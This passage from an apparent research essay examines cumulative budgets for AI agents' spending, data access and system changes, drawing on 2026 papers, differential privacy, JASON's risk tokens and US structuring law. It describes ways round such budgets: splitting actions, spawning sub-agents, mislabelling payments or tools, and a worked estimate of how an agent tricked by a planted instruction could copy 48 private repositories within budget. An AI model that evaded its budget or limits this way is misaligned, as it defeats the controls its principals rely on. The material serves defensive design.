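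To check whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without using those terms. Twelve had reports of the same kind. Only one person labelled these reports, and many of the labels are based on a title and one comment. The check still supports the claim that the problem occurs in many unrelated projects.

#### Comparing ways to enforce a cap

Khan recreated a retry loop from the catalogue and tested three kinds of control with live models. The cap was $0.0054, about half a cent:

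- Limits on the number of steps or turns let spending reach as much as 14 times the cap. They don't measure money, but the catalogue includes users who had relied on them to control costs.
- Controls that add up costs afterwards, such as the LiteLLM proxy, passed the cap by one call.
- Khan's own library, which reserves the maximum cost before each call, never passed the cap.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds because, with one of Anthropic's models, the library stayed within the half-cent cap by doing no work. Its cautious estimate put even a single call above the cap. In a more informative test with a two-cent cap, all five other controls exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and the library never did.

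The advantage comes from checking a safe estimate of its cost before each call, not from the library. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimate did just as well. A version with a rougher estimate also checked before each call, but it spent 168% of the cap with an Anthropic model.

Providers' monthly caps mostly resemble the controls that check after each call, with an added delay. They work best as a backstop for a check that the customer's own software makes before each call. If that software failed or an agent bypassed it, the provider's cap would still apply.

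### Whether hard caps should be the default

Most customers get a hard cap only if they ask for one. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that providers should set one by default. Coding agents make it easy to start services that charge by use, so more people will run up costs they didn't foresee. If a customer sleeps through a warning sent at midnight, the loop from the earlier example, at $50 an hour, would cost another $400 by eight in the morning. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded checkbox that makes them responsible for the charges.

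The main objection to a cap is that it can stop a service that is working properly. OpenAI warns customers that hard limits can interrupt production traffic, meaning requests from real users. AWS designed its spend limits for experiments and learning, and recommends them for production only where a brief pause is acceptable. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. That is surely true of a hobbyist, but an online shop that takes in $20,000 a day might prefer to pay the bill.

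A fixed cap can also cut off legitimate tasks that cost more than expected. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 24 ordinary agent workflows under two spending rules. Only 13 succeeded with a fixed cap of $0.10, compared with 22 when the allowance grew as the agent made progress. The cap had looked generous because the most expensive legitimate session in their main experiments cost $0.025. The comparison used one small model and few workflows, but it shows how a limit based on past spending can fail when tasks get longer.

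When a company caps monthly spending on a publicly accessible service such as a chatbot, anyone who can make the service spend money can use up the budget and take it offline. Without a cap, the same attack costs the company money but leaves the service running.

These are stronger arguments against compulsory caps than against default ones. A shop that can't tolerate an interruption could tick Willison's checkbox, while a beginner who never opens the billing settings would have protection. Choosing the default amount is harder, because it has to be low enough to protect beginners without interrupting growing businesses that forgot about it. AWS tries to avoid such interruptions by not letting customers set a limit below $20 or its own estimate of their likely spending, whichever is higher.

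Anthropic's tier caps already work as a default of this kind, because a new customer can't spend more than the cap without moving to a higher tier. Mistral AI's workspaces, however, have no monthly cap unless an administrator sets one (*Manage Workspace usage and limits*). Firebase, Google's service for building apps, prompts customers who move to its pay-as-you-go plan to set a budget, but that budget only sends alerts. Those customers are among the people Willison has in mind, and a prompt to set a hard cap would protect them better.

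## Budgets for data access and for changes to a system

Money spent adds up, so a ledger of payments also tracks what the principal has lost. Harm from reading data doesn't add up this way. Reading the same file twice does no more harm than reading it once, and an agent can read a thousand entries in a public phone directory without learning anything secret. Reading a single password, however, may give the agent access to everything the password protects.

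Two tables that are harmless on their own can also identify a person when joined. In the 1990s, the agency that insured Massachusetts state employees released their hospital records, without names, to researchers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20. Both tables gave each person's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. The governor, William Weld, was one of six voters on the roll with his date of birth. Three of the six were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital records.

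The harm from changes to a system can be just as uneven. Deleting two of three backups does little damage if the third works, but deleting the third as well may lose the data for good. Stopping all ten servers behind a website at once takes the site offline, while restarting them one at a time may go unnoticed.

A budget that counts every record or deletion equally still removes an agent's gain from splitting a large action into smaller ones, but it limits harm only if the number of records or deletions roughly reflects the harm done.

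### Counting records and bytes

The simplest data budget caps the number of records an agent may read. A support agent that needs a few dozen customer records a day could have a cap of 1,000, which would stop it from copying a database of a million customers. The software only has to count records, so nobody has to judge how sensitive each one is.

Bytes are a worse unit for a cap. A password may take up 20 bytes and a photograph five million, so a cap of one million bytes would block the photograph but allow 50,000 passwords.

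How much of a data budget a query uses also depends on whether the software counts rows read or rows returned. To calculate an average salary, a database may read a million rows and return one number. That query counts as one unit under a cap on rows returned and a million under a cap on rows read. The average reveals almost nothing about any employee, so counting rows returned reflects the harm more closely. But if the agent asks for the average salary of a group with one member, it learns that person's salary, and the query still counts as one unit under the cap on rows returned.

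A principal can charge more for sensitive items, say 1,000 units for a password and 1 unit for a directory entry. This deals with the password but not with the hospital records and the voter roll, because each item's charge stays the same whatever else the agent has read.

### Charging for combinations

The charge can instead depend on what the agent already knows. Let *A* be the set of things it has read, and let Φ(*A*) be the harm if all of them leaked together. Reading a new item *x* then costs

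Φ(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − Φ(*A*)

This is Chen's charge on a running total, applied to the set of data the agent has read so far instead of to an amount. Suppose the charge is 0 for the voter roll alone, 1 for the hospital records alone, and 100 for both together. An agent that reads the hospital records first uses 1 unit of its budget, then 99 more when it reads the voter roll. In the other order, it uses 0 and then 100. With a budget of 50, it can read either table but not both, and it can't reduce the charge by reading them in smaller pieces.

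Φ is difficult to write because somebody has to work out which combinations of tables are dangerous, and a hundred tables form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Even a complete list of dangerous combinations covers only the tables the organisation knows about. The insurance agency in Massachusetts did not control the Cambridge voter roll, and an agent with web access can find a second table that is not in any ledger.

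Grouping related documents reduces the work of budgeting data access. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of ways to stop employees from misusing their access, describes a 2007 model by Althebyan and Panda that groups documents into clusters. The model tracks what an employee already knows and how documents depend on one another, and refuses access once the employee's knowledge of a cluster passes a limit.

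*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a cruder rule that bans combinations of action types. For example, an agent may read confidential documents or send external email, but not both in the same session. The software records the types of action the agent has taken and refuses any action that would complete a banned pair. It also checks for a list of longer sequences to catch indirect routes, such as reading a document, writing it into another file and sending that file to a colleague.

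The full list of banned pairs blocked all 544 benchmark attacks that tried to steal data. With one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. Muruaga wrote a separate list of three to nine pairs for each benchmark area. The results therefore show that the bans work once somebody has found the right pairs, and that omitting one pair can let many attacks through. They are weaker evidence that a company could find all the pairs for its own systems.

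The bans also block legitimate work, such as summarising a confidential report and emailing the summary to a customer. In tests with a live model, Muruaga's whole system, which includes several other checks, reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points without approvals and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some refused actions.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-developed budget for data. It applies to statistics, such as counts and averages, that software releases after adding random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. A noisy query *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

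Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here exp(ε) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon), which stands for the privacy loss. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any answer at most 1.105 times as likely as before.

Suppose an agent asks how many of a company's 200 employees have diabetes, then asks again with the newest employee left out. Exact answers of 31 and 30 would together reveal that the newest employee has diabetes, though neither would alone. With the usual noise for ε = 0.1, each answer is typically off by about 14, so the agent can't reliably detect a difference of one.

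The software draws fresh noise for each answer, so the limits for successive answers multiply. Because exp(ε₁) × exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂), the losses add up:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*

This rule is called basic composition. The two diabetes queries together have a loss of at most 0.2. Someone who first thought it equally likely that the newest employee did or didn't have diabetes could be at most 55% sure after seeing both answers. A company that sets a total budget of 1 allows ten such queries, after which that person could be at most 73% sure. A budget of 5 would raise that limit to 99%.

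Basic composition holds even if the agent chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. It also holds whatever other tables the agent has, so a voter roll bought for $20 doesn't weaken the guarantee. Noise makes the budget possible because it gives each query a privacy loss that can be added to the others, which isn't true of the harm from exact answers.

Splitting a query does not help the agent either. If it asks the same question ten times at ε = 0.1 and averages the answers, the typical error is about 4.5. Asking once at ε = 1 uses the same total budget and gives a typical error of 1.4.

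Adding the privacy losses of individual queries gives an upper limit on the total, and the true loss over many queries is often smaller. For a hundred queries at ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total of 10. A more advanced theorem gives about 6.3, if the company accepts up to a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. If the ledger uses the lower figure, the company can answer more queries from the same budget.

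#### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy covers noisy statistics but not an agent that reads files. An agent that ships a parcel needs the customer's exact address, and random noise would make it useless. Exact answers also violate the definition of differential privacy. A given answer has probability one if the record contains it and zero otherwise, so no finite ε satisfies the formula, and reading a single private record exceeds any finite budget.

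The guarantee protects individual people in the data, not secrets about the data as a whole. It does little to help a company hide its total sales, because the noise is meant to be small compared with such totals. The method also works better on large databases, since an error of 14 ruins a count among 200 employees but hardly matters among 200,000 customers.

It therefore suits an agent that can analyse a large dataset only through a query interface. If the agent can also open the underlying files, the ledger will count its queries but not what it reads from the files.

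Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards institute, but a lack of standards makes it hard to judge a product's privacy guarantee. NIST gives the example of a vendor claiming that nobody could identify a person in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess such claims. Buyers have reason to ask for the total ε and the period it covers, since a low figure gives much weaker protection if the budget refills every day.

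### Pricing documents in risk tokens

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a different budget in a 2004 report for the Department of Defense, for documents whose exact text people need to read. At the time, access to classified documents depended on a person's clearance. Someone cleared to read secret documents faced the same check for the ten-thousandth as for the first, much as an agent with a per-action limit faces the same check for every payment.

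According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the JASON panel imagined the government starting by setting an acceptable number of secret and top secret documents to lose each year. The number had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The government would then share more documents until risk was "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". The budget was therefore meant to let people read more than the existing rules allowed, as well as to limit risk.

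The budget would be in tokens. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), one token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, which would encourage people to choose safer forms. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON considered a paper copy riskier than a single display on a secure screen. If a paper copy required five tokens, for example, an analyst with 200 tokens a year could print 40 documents or view 200 on a screen.

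This difference is less useful for AI agents. An agent that reads a document has an exact copy of the text, while a person who sees it on a screen has to remember or photograph it. The amount that access deducts from an agent's budget would be better based on whether the agent can send the text anywhere.

*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes JASON's three-phase plan, in which the organisation first measures risk, then caps the risk for each document, and finally limits the number of tokens to cap the expected damage across the whole organisation. The paper argues that this last limit holds even if the risk estimates are inaccurate. The number of tokens does stay within the limit, but the damage can exceed the plan if access to a document requires too few tokens, as happened with undercharged orders in the simulated fleet of purchasing agents.

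Somebody also has to decide who gets the tokens. JASON proposed that staff request them and managers pass them down the hierarchy, and mentioned a market as another possibility. Molloy and colleagues simulated a market in which employees bid for tokens, and found that it balanced risk and benefit better than the other methods they tried. Their model assumes that employees can estimate what a document is worth to their work and that they bid rationally and in their own interest. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no built-in reason to save tokens. A principal therefore can't rely on prices alone to make it careful.

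In JASON's scheme, the number of tokens needed to access a document depends on the document, the reader and the form of access. According to Parkinson and colleagues' comparison of such schemes, it does not depend on which documents the reader already has. Two documents that are dangerous only together would therefore require the same number of tokens as two unrelated ones, and the token budget would not account for the danger of combining them.

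### Limits on deletions and outages

Administrators have used budgets for changes since before AI agents existed, mostly to contain mistakes. Microsoft Entra, a service that manages staff accounts, can copy changes from a company's own directory. If somebody accidentally excludes a department from the copying, thousands of accounts appear to be missing and Entra prepares to delete them. To prevent accidental deletions, its synchronisation tool counts the deletions waiting in each run and stops if they exceed a threshold (500 by default). An administrator can then review the list and decide whether to let the deletions proceed.

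The check works well for this kind of mistake because the software has the whole batch before it acts. When an agent deletes accounts one at a time, the total isn't known in advance, so a budget for agents has to count deletions as they happen.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the size of the company or the importance of each account. A company with 400 accounts could lose all of them without reaching 500, so it should set a lower number. Deleting the only administrator's account counts the same as deleting the account of an intern who left last year. The count also restarts with each run. At Entra's usual interval of 30 minutes, a process that deleted 500 accounts per run could delete 24,000 a day without triggering the check.

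Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of servers, runs several copies of a program at once, in units called pods. An administrator can set a disruption budget, which is either the minimum number of pods that must stay available or the maximum number that may be out of service at the same time. If a program has ten pods and at least eight must be available, a maintenance tool can remove two. Kubernetes rejects the tool's request to remove a third until a replacement is ready.

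By the end of the day, the tool may have removed all ten pods, or removed each of them five times, without ever having more than two out of service at once. A cap of two removals a day would have stopped the maintenance after the second removal.

### What happens when the agent undoes a change

Entra's threshold caps a flow, the number of deletions during a run. Kubernetes' disruption budget caps a state, the number of pods out of service now. Undoing a change reduces the state but leaves the flow as it was. Suppose an agent can disable user accounts, with a cap of 20:

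| What the agent does | Accounts disabled today (flow) | Accounts disabled now (state) |
|---|---|---|
| Disables 20 accounts | 20 | 20 |
| Restores 15 of them | 20 | 5 |
| Tries to disable 15 others | 35, so refused | 20, so allowed |

A cap on how many changes are in effect at once makes sense when the harm ends once a change is undone. If a server is out of service for two minutes and then returns, the outage will probably cause no further harm. The cap also gives the agent a reason to undo its changes, because restoring one account lets it disable another.

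For reading data, a cap on the state, such as the number of files open at once, is almost useless. An agent limited to one open file at a time can open a thousand in turn and copy each before closing it. Closing a file doesn't undo the reading, just as recalling an email doesn't remove what the recipient has already learned from it. Limiting these harms requires a cap on the flow, such as the total number of files read or emails sent over a period.

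An agent may only partly undo an action. For example, it might delete an account and create a new one with the same name but without the old one's files and permissions. If the software only counts accounts, it will treat the damage as repaired, so it should check that a restored item works before returning anything to the budget. Kubernetes does this for pods, counting a pod as available only when the pod reports that it is ready.

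A cap on the state also doesn't limit how long a change lasts, so two of the ten pods could stay out of service for a month. A principal who cares about this can count each minute a pod is out of service against the budget, or combine two caps, such as two pods out of service at once and 50 removals a day.

#### Charging for access by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents by the minute for permissions. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and leases others, drawing on a budget that slowly refills. The charge for a permission stops as soon as the agent gives it up. The rate rises as the agent gets closer to a dangerous combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The system charges 1.5 times the basic rate for every extra permission when one of these is present and three times when two are. It never allows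 all three.

Their worked example gives a coding agent a budget of 600 units. Permission to read a public project's code uses 1.5 units a minute, and permission to read and write it uses 12. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write permission for six more and then gives up both, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The rates were chosen for illustration, and the numbers don't come from an experiment.

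The system also records what the agent has read. Private data stays marked as present for the rest of the session, and the agent can't remove the mark by giving up its access. In the example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it, and the system blocks publication even after the agent's read access has ended.

The per-minute charge is a poor limit on copying, though. In the example, the tricked agent keeps its access open, so its budget runs out after it has obtained eight private code repositories. If it instead copied each one in ten seconds and then gave up access, I calculate from the example's charges, including the surcharge for repeated requests, that it could copy all 48 private repositories in eight minutes and use only about 160 of its 600 units. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and recommend a ban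 or approval for each use where misuse can't be undone. A charge per repository copied would be another remedy.

### Several ceilings at once

Money, data access and changes to a system can't all be measured in one unit, so some designs keep several totals, as Ye and Tan's contracts do. These designs let the agent act only if no total would exceed its limit.

Muruaga's design has six ceilings:

- how many times agents may delegate the work onward
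- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage an agent could do to the resources it uses
- the number of irreversible effects
- the highest class of sensitive data that an agent may handle
- the extent to which it may combine actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

Blast radius, irreversible effects and computing cost add up over a session, but the sensitivity ceiling works like a per-action limit because it allows an agent to read any number of documents up to a given class. The design also keeps a separate approval threshold for single high-impact actions.

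Separate budgets keep an agent from trading one kind of harm for another. If a single score combined everything, an agent that spent less on computing could send more irreversible payments. With separate ceilings, an agent that has made its two permitted transfers can't make a third, however little it has spent on computing. The drawback is that work stops as soon as any one budget runs out. An agent with $4 left for computing but no allowance left for irreversible effects can't send the email that would finish its task.

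The ceiling on blast radius still combines different kinds of harm. Each resource gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects (40%), how hard the damage is to reverse (40%) and how sensitive the data is (20%). Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. Seven calendar entries therefore add up to 0.98, which is higher than the score for the database that the whole company depends on.

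Because sensitivity has a low weight, a password could again score too low. If an assessor gave a password the maximum score for sensitivity but the same scores as a calendar entry for reach and reversibility, its total would be 0.32, less than a shared document's. A better assessment would score the password at least as high as whatever it gives access to.

There is little evidence yet of how well the six ceilings work. In Muruaga's main test, which forced a model to attempt attacks, the blocking was attributed to the banned combinations, the approvals and a check against the user's task, with none attributed to the budget ceilings. A smaller test confirmed that the software refuses a third transfer when the limit is two. Muruaga also proves that an agent further down a chain of delegation can't have a larger blast radius than the one before it. The proof covers only a single chain, so it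 establishes attenuation but not conservation.

### Activity moves to what the budget doesn't count

When a budget limits one kind of action, an agent can often reach its goal with another. If deletions are capped, it can overwrite files with empty text, and if emails are capped, it can put the same message in a shared document. The agent may not intend to evade the budget, since it may just try another tool when one returns an error.

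People did the same under the classification system that JASON criticised. JASON found that some users avoided the system entirely, according to Secrecy News. The military treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised rules, and staff under-classified documents to make them easier to carry between meetings. A token budget for classified documents would not have counted any of these workarounds.

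Mislabeled tools can create the same gap for agents. In one of Muruaga's tests, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because they used two tools that export data but were labeled as writing data, so the ban on reading data and then sending it out did not apply. With the correct label, the ban would have blocked all 60.

Kubernetes applies its disruption budget when a tool asks it to evict a pod, but not when a user with sufficient permission deletes the pod directly. If a principal gives an agent both permissions, the agent can bypass the budget. Removing the agent's permission to delete pods would fix this without any new accounting.

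More generally, a budget should count an effect at a point that every route to it passes through. A storage system can count files that lose their contents, whether the agent deletes or overwrites them, and a network gateway can count data leaving the company through any tool. Parkinson and colleagues call complete coverage the most demanding assumption in their design, because a tool may hold credentials that the ledger's operator doesn't know about. In their GitHub example, an agent that needs two read-only tools for one repository can receive a credential that gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

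Principals could also try to steer agents by showing them how much each route would count against a budget. Without this information, models don't reliably choose the less powerful route. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether showing the amounts in their design would change this, and they propose an experiment that compares showing them with and without an enforced budget.

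## Scope: whose actions draw on the same budget

Suppose a company gives each sub-agent a budget of 250, and an orchestrator starts eight sub-agents. None of them can spend more than 250, but together they can spend 2,000. In general, if each of *k* spenders has its own budget *B*, the total can reach

*k* × *B*

This holds whether the spenders are sessions, agents or accounts. If their budgets differ, the total can reach the sum of the budgets.

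If each spender has its own budget *B*, an orchestrator can move a total *T* without approval by using *T*/*B* spenders, rounded up. For example, four sub-agents with budgets of 250 each can move 1,000. The formula resembles the one for splitting payments, with spenders in place of payments. A cumulative budget leaves open what counts as one spender, much as a per-action threshold does for one action.

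The budget is still the better control wherever spenders are harder to create than payments. An agent usually decides how to divide its work into actions, but new sessions, sub-agents and accounts usually come from software that the agent doesn't control and that can refuse to create them. If that software never refuses, neither *k* nor the total has a limit.

### Seven candidate scopes

| Scope | Who can create a new one | What its budget limits | What it wrongly lumps together |
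|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Anyone who can open one, often the agent's own software | One conversation or run | Unrelated requests in the same conversation |
| Task | Whoever decides where a task begins and ends, often the agent | The cost of one goal | Research and purchase, so a long search can use up the money for buying |
| Agent | Whoever can start or register another copy | Everything that one named agent does | The requests of all the users it serves |
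| Chain of delegation | Whoever starts the first agent | The first agent and all its sub-agents | A sub-agent stuck in a loop and those working normally |
| User | Whoever opens accounts | All the agents that work for one person | That person's urgent and trivial work |
| Organisation | Only people who can set up a new company or billing account | All the organisation's agents | Departments that have nothing to do with one another |
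| Purpose | Whoever labels the spending | All spending toward one aim | Separate needs that share a label |

A separate budget for each agent is easy to set up because most payment records already include the agent's name. But the total amount agents can spend depends on how the company registers its software. Fifty copies of a program registered under separate names get fifty budgets. If a single copy serves fifty customers, they all share one budget, and the first customer can use it up.

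When one budget covers the whole chain of delegation, an agent can't get extra budget by starting sub-agents. Zhang's Agent libOS and *Concordat* both keep sub-agents within such a budget, but neither helps if somebody starts a second chain for the same job.

Setting a budget by purpose comes closest to what most principals care about. A company that budgets 5,000 for a conference wants to spend 5,000 on it, however many people and agents make the bookings. But this requires knowing what each payment is for. If the agent labels its own payments, it can call the venue "conference" and the catering "staff welfare" and draw on two budgets. Without reliable labels, the software has to infer which payments belong together, and it can fail when one entity appears under several identities, as Kurady and colleagues' detector does.

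A budget can also count spending by recipient. The coupon rule in *Insuring Every Action* keeps a total for each customer and doesn't charge the first $50 to the budget, so someone with ten customer accounts could still collect $500 without drawing on it. Opening that many accounts usually takes only some spare email addresses.

Narrow budgets are easy to multiply by starting more agents, but a wide budget mixes unrelated work. A principal can get some of the benefit of both by checking each action against several budgets at once, as a ledger does when it reserves money for the agent, its workflow and the organisation together. If each of the eight sub-agents has a budget of 250 and the chain has a budget of 600, together they can spend 600 instead of 2,000, and starting a ninth doesn't raise that total. The widest budget that nobody can duplicate limits total spending, and the narrower ones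 limit how much of it each agent or workflow can use.

### Letting the infrastructure issue identities

Giving each sub-agent its own budget limits total usage only to the extent that the system controls who can create sub-agents. Several designs from 2026 therefore prevent the agent from creating new budget holders.

Parkinson and colleagues attach the budget to the owner's "credential lineage", which is all the credentials that derive from the same original grant. Sub-agents share their parent's budget. Only the software that issues credentials can open a new session, which it does when the owner starts a task, so an agent can't clear its record by asking for a new session.

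The lineage also shares the surcharge on repeated requests. In the worked example, an agent asks for access to one private code repository a minute, and the surcharge rises from 1.16 times the normal rate for the first request to 2.97 times for the eighth. Eight sub-agents that made one request each would face the same rising surcharge, because it depends on all earlier requests in the lineage, including any the software refused. The scheme covers only the owner's systems. The software can't follow data that an agent passes to somebody else's agent, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how owners who work together should share or divide a budget.

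#### One grant for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against an attacker who plants text in tool results to make an agent waste tokens, for example through endless retries. If each retry came with a new budget, the attacker could keep the agent using tokens for as long as the errors continued.

Their design relies on a trusted program, called the Host, that the agent can't change. It works as follows:

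1. Before the run, the Host lays out the task as a fixed set of subtasks and records which ones depend on which.
2. When the subtasks that come first are complete, the Host grants the next one a token budget. It checks completion against business records, such as the status of an order, and ignores the agent's own claim to have finished.
3. The Host stores the grant permanently under the subtask's identity.
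4. If the agent retries, restarts, takes a new identity or renames the subtask, the Host finds the earlier grant and issues no other.

The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't add a subtask that carries a budget. The Host also draws every grant from one pool for the run, so their total can't exceed the run's cap.

Failures don't increase the budget either. The Host sets aside a fixed fraction of the cap for recovery, and every interrupted subtask draws on that reserve. If the cap is 100,000 tokens and the fraction is a tenth, all the failures in a run share 10,000 tokens. A limit on recovery attempts also covers the whole run.

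The method suits work with a known structure, such as processing a return, because somebody has to describe the subtasks in advance. It would be much harder to apply to an open-ended research question, where the agent discovers the steps as it goes. The cap covers only a single run. If customers can start as many runs as they like, *k* is the number of runs, and the company needs another budget for each customer or for the whole service.

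#### Sub-agents without an identity

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, which uses coding agents to improve a program through many rounds of changes and tests. An orchestrator starts sub-agents, and each one works on one candidate program. The budget is a quota on these sub-agent tasks, set at 50 in the main comparisons.

Separate software creates a limited pool of task identifiers. Whenever the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, a program outside the agent's control intercepts the request, takes the next identifier from the pool and writes it into the sub-agent's instructions. If the pool holds four identifiers and the orchestrator starts ten sub-agents, six get none, and the ledger counts only four tasks. The orchestrator can't stockpile identifiers, because the software counts unused ones before it creates more.

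This works even if agents report dishonestly, because the ledger records when tasks start and stop from the coding tool's reports. But the quota counts tasks, not tokens. If the coding tool lets the six extra sub-agents run anyway, they could add to the model bill even though the ledger shows the quota intact. A company that worries about the bill should also keep a token budget for the whole chain.

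### How the law decides who counts as one

US banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000, so the authorities had to decide which transactions to add together. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, as it stood in August 2026, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its US branches. Exceeding the limit triggers a report but doesn't block the transaction, so in agent-budget terms the limit is an alert.

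The words "by or on behalf of" create two totals, one for the person who hands over the cash and another for the person or company whose money it is. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) gives an example of each in FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012):

- Someone deposits $5,000 in their own account and, later that day, $6,000 in their employer's account. The money belongs to two parties, but the same person made both deposits, so a bank that knows this must report $11,000.
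- An employee of Company A deposits $6,000, and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000. Two people made the deposits, but the companies have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. The bank has concluded that they aren't independent, so it should report $11,000.

A ledger for AI agents could keep the same two totals by charging each payment to both the agent that makes it and the principal it is made for. The agent's total would show when one agent overspends across several users, and the principal's total would show when several agents overspend for one user.

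FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner, but a bank can conclude otherwise from the facts, for example if they share staff and premises or if one repeatedly pays another's expenses. FinCEN adds that no single rule settles every case. An agent platform could similarly treat registered accounts as separate at first and merge those that share a payment card or pass money back and forth. Somebody would still have to judge the doubtful cases, so this kind of scope takes more work to run than a simple count of identities.

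#### Transactions that nobody sees together

A bank has to add transactions together only if it knows about them. In an older ruling, FinCEN considered a licensed financial business with two agents (people or firms that act for it). Each agent handled a transaction without knowing about the other, but the business knew about both, so it had to add them together and file the report. Similarly, the ledger for a group of AI agents should be kept by whoever can see all their payments, since no agent can be expected to know what the others have spent.

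Banks don't see deposits made at other banks. Someone who deposits $9,000 in cash at each of three banks on the same day has deposited $27,000, but no bank records a total above $10,000. This is the *k* × *B* problem, with each bank keeping a separate ledger.

Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making structuring a separate offence, after several federal appeals courts had found that existing law didn't cover it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. The eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* prohibits structuring a transaction, or helping someone else do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules.

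The legal definition of structuring is very broad. Wolters Kluwer's *“Structuring” and your obligations with respect to structuring* describes it as covering transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, even if the total doesn't exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. The definition also covers people who act together, according to the text of the regulation on QuickCEN. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5324*.

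Such a broad rule doesn't catch honest people because it depends on the person's purpose. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 in cash every day and deposits it every evening commits no offence. A court can investigate why someone divided a deposit, but a ledger check that must finish in a few microseconds leaves no time for that. An agent budget can therefore copy the rule that adds transactions together, while the ban on structuring is better enforced in a later audit, when someone can read the agent's records and compare several ledgers.

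The $10,000 figure dates from 1970, and in July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Raising it would not change the rules on whose transactions count together.

#### One need, several purchases

Public procurement law defines scope by purpose. Public bodies in the European Union must invite competing bids under EU rules for purchases above certain values. The EU's 2014 procurement directive forbids them to split a purchase in a way that escapes those rules, unless they have objective reasons. US federal rules have long banned buyers from splitting one requirement to stay below a purchasing threshold.

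The directive also sets out who counts as one buyer. A public body must add up the purchases of its separate units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its own procurement may count its purchases alone. The rule depends more on who is responsible for the decision than on whose name is on the order. By the same rule, eight sub-agents carrying out one orchestrator's plan would count as one buyer, while two agents serving different departments with their own managers might count as two.

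### When one spender can starve the rest

The wider the scope, the more work stops when one spender uses up the budget. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent under an attacker's control can spend its lineage's whole budget and block legitimate work. They class this as an attack on availability rather than a safety failure, because the budget still limits what the attacker can do. In a hospital or a payroll department, though, stopping an agent's work may do nearly as much harm as letting it act wrongly.

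A ceiling for each spender reduces the problem. If a shared budget is *B* and no spender may use more than *b* of it, at least *B*/*b* spenders have to misbehave to exhaust it. For example, if forty agents share a budget of 2,000 with a ceiling of 250 each, eight faulty agents can leave nothing for the other 32.

A ceiling of 50 would guarantee every agent a share but bring back the waste of dividing the budget in advance. A ceiling between the two figures allows more flexibility but carries some risk of starvation. In the simulated fleet of purchasing agents, for instance, limiting each agent to 5% of the budget more than halved the amount an attacker could take.

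All this assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of spenders. An attacker who can create identities freely can create *B*/*b* of them, and the ceiling then protects nobody. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

### Quotas inside a shared privacy budget

Web browsers face an extreme form of Sybil attack, because anyone can register a domain name for a few dollars and browser makers don't control who gets one. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a budget for this setting in *Big Bird*.

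The budget is for the Attribution API, a web standard still in development that lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases without tracking people across sites. The browser keeps its own record of the ads a user has seen. When the user buys something, the shop can ask for a report. The browser sends it encrypted, and a separate service combines many reports and adds noise, as differential privacy requires. Before each report, the browser deducts the privacy loss from a budget. Once the budget is used up, reports contain no data.

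The standard originally relied mainly on a separate budget for each advertiser. If *k* advertisers pool what they learn, their privacy losses add up, which is the *k* × *B* bound again. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that separate budgets also fail when nobody pools anything, for two reasons:

- **Shared data.** The ads a user sees depend on bids from many advertisers, and those bids depend on what the advertisers learned earlier. One advertiser's new data can therefore contain traces of another's results.
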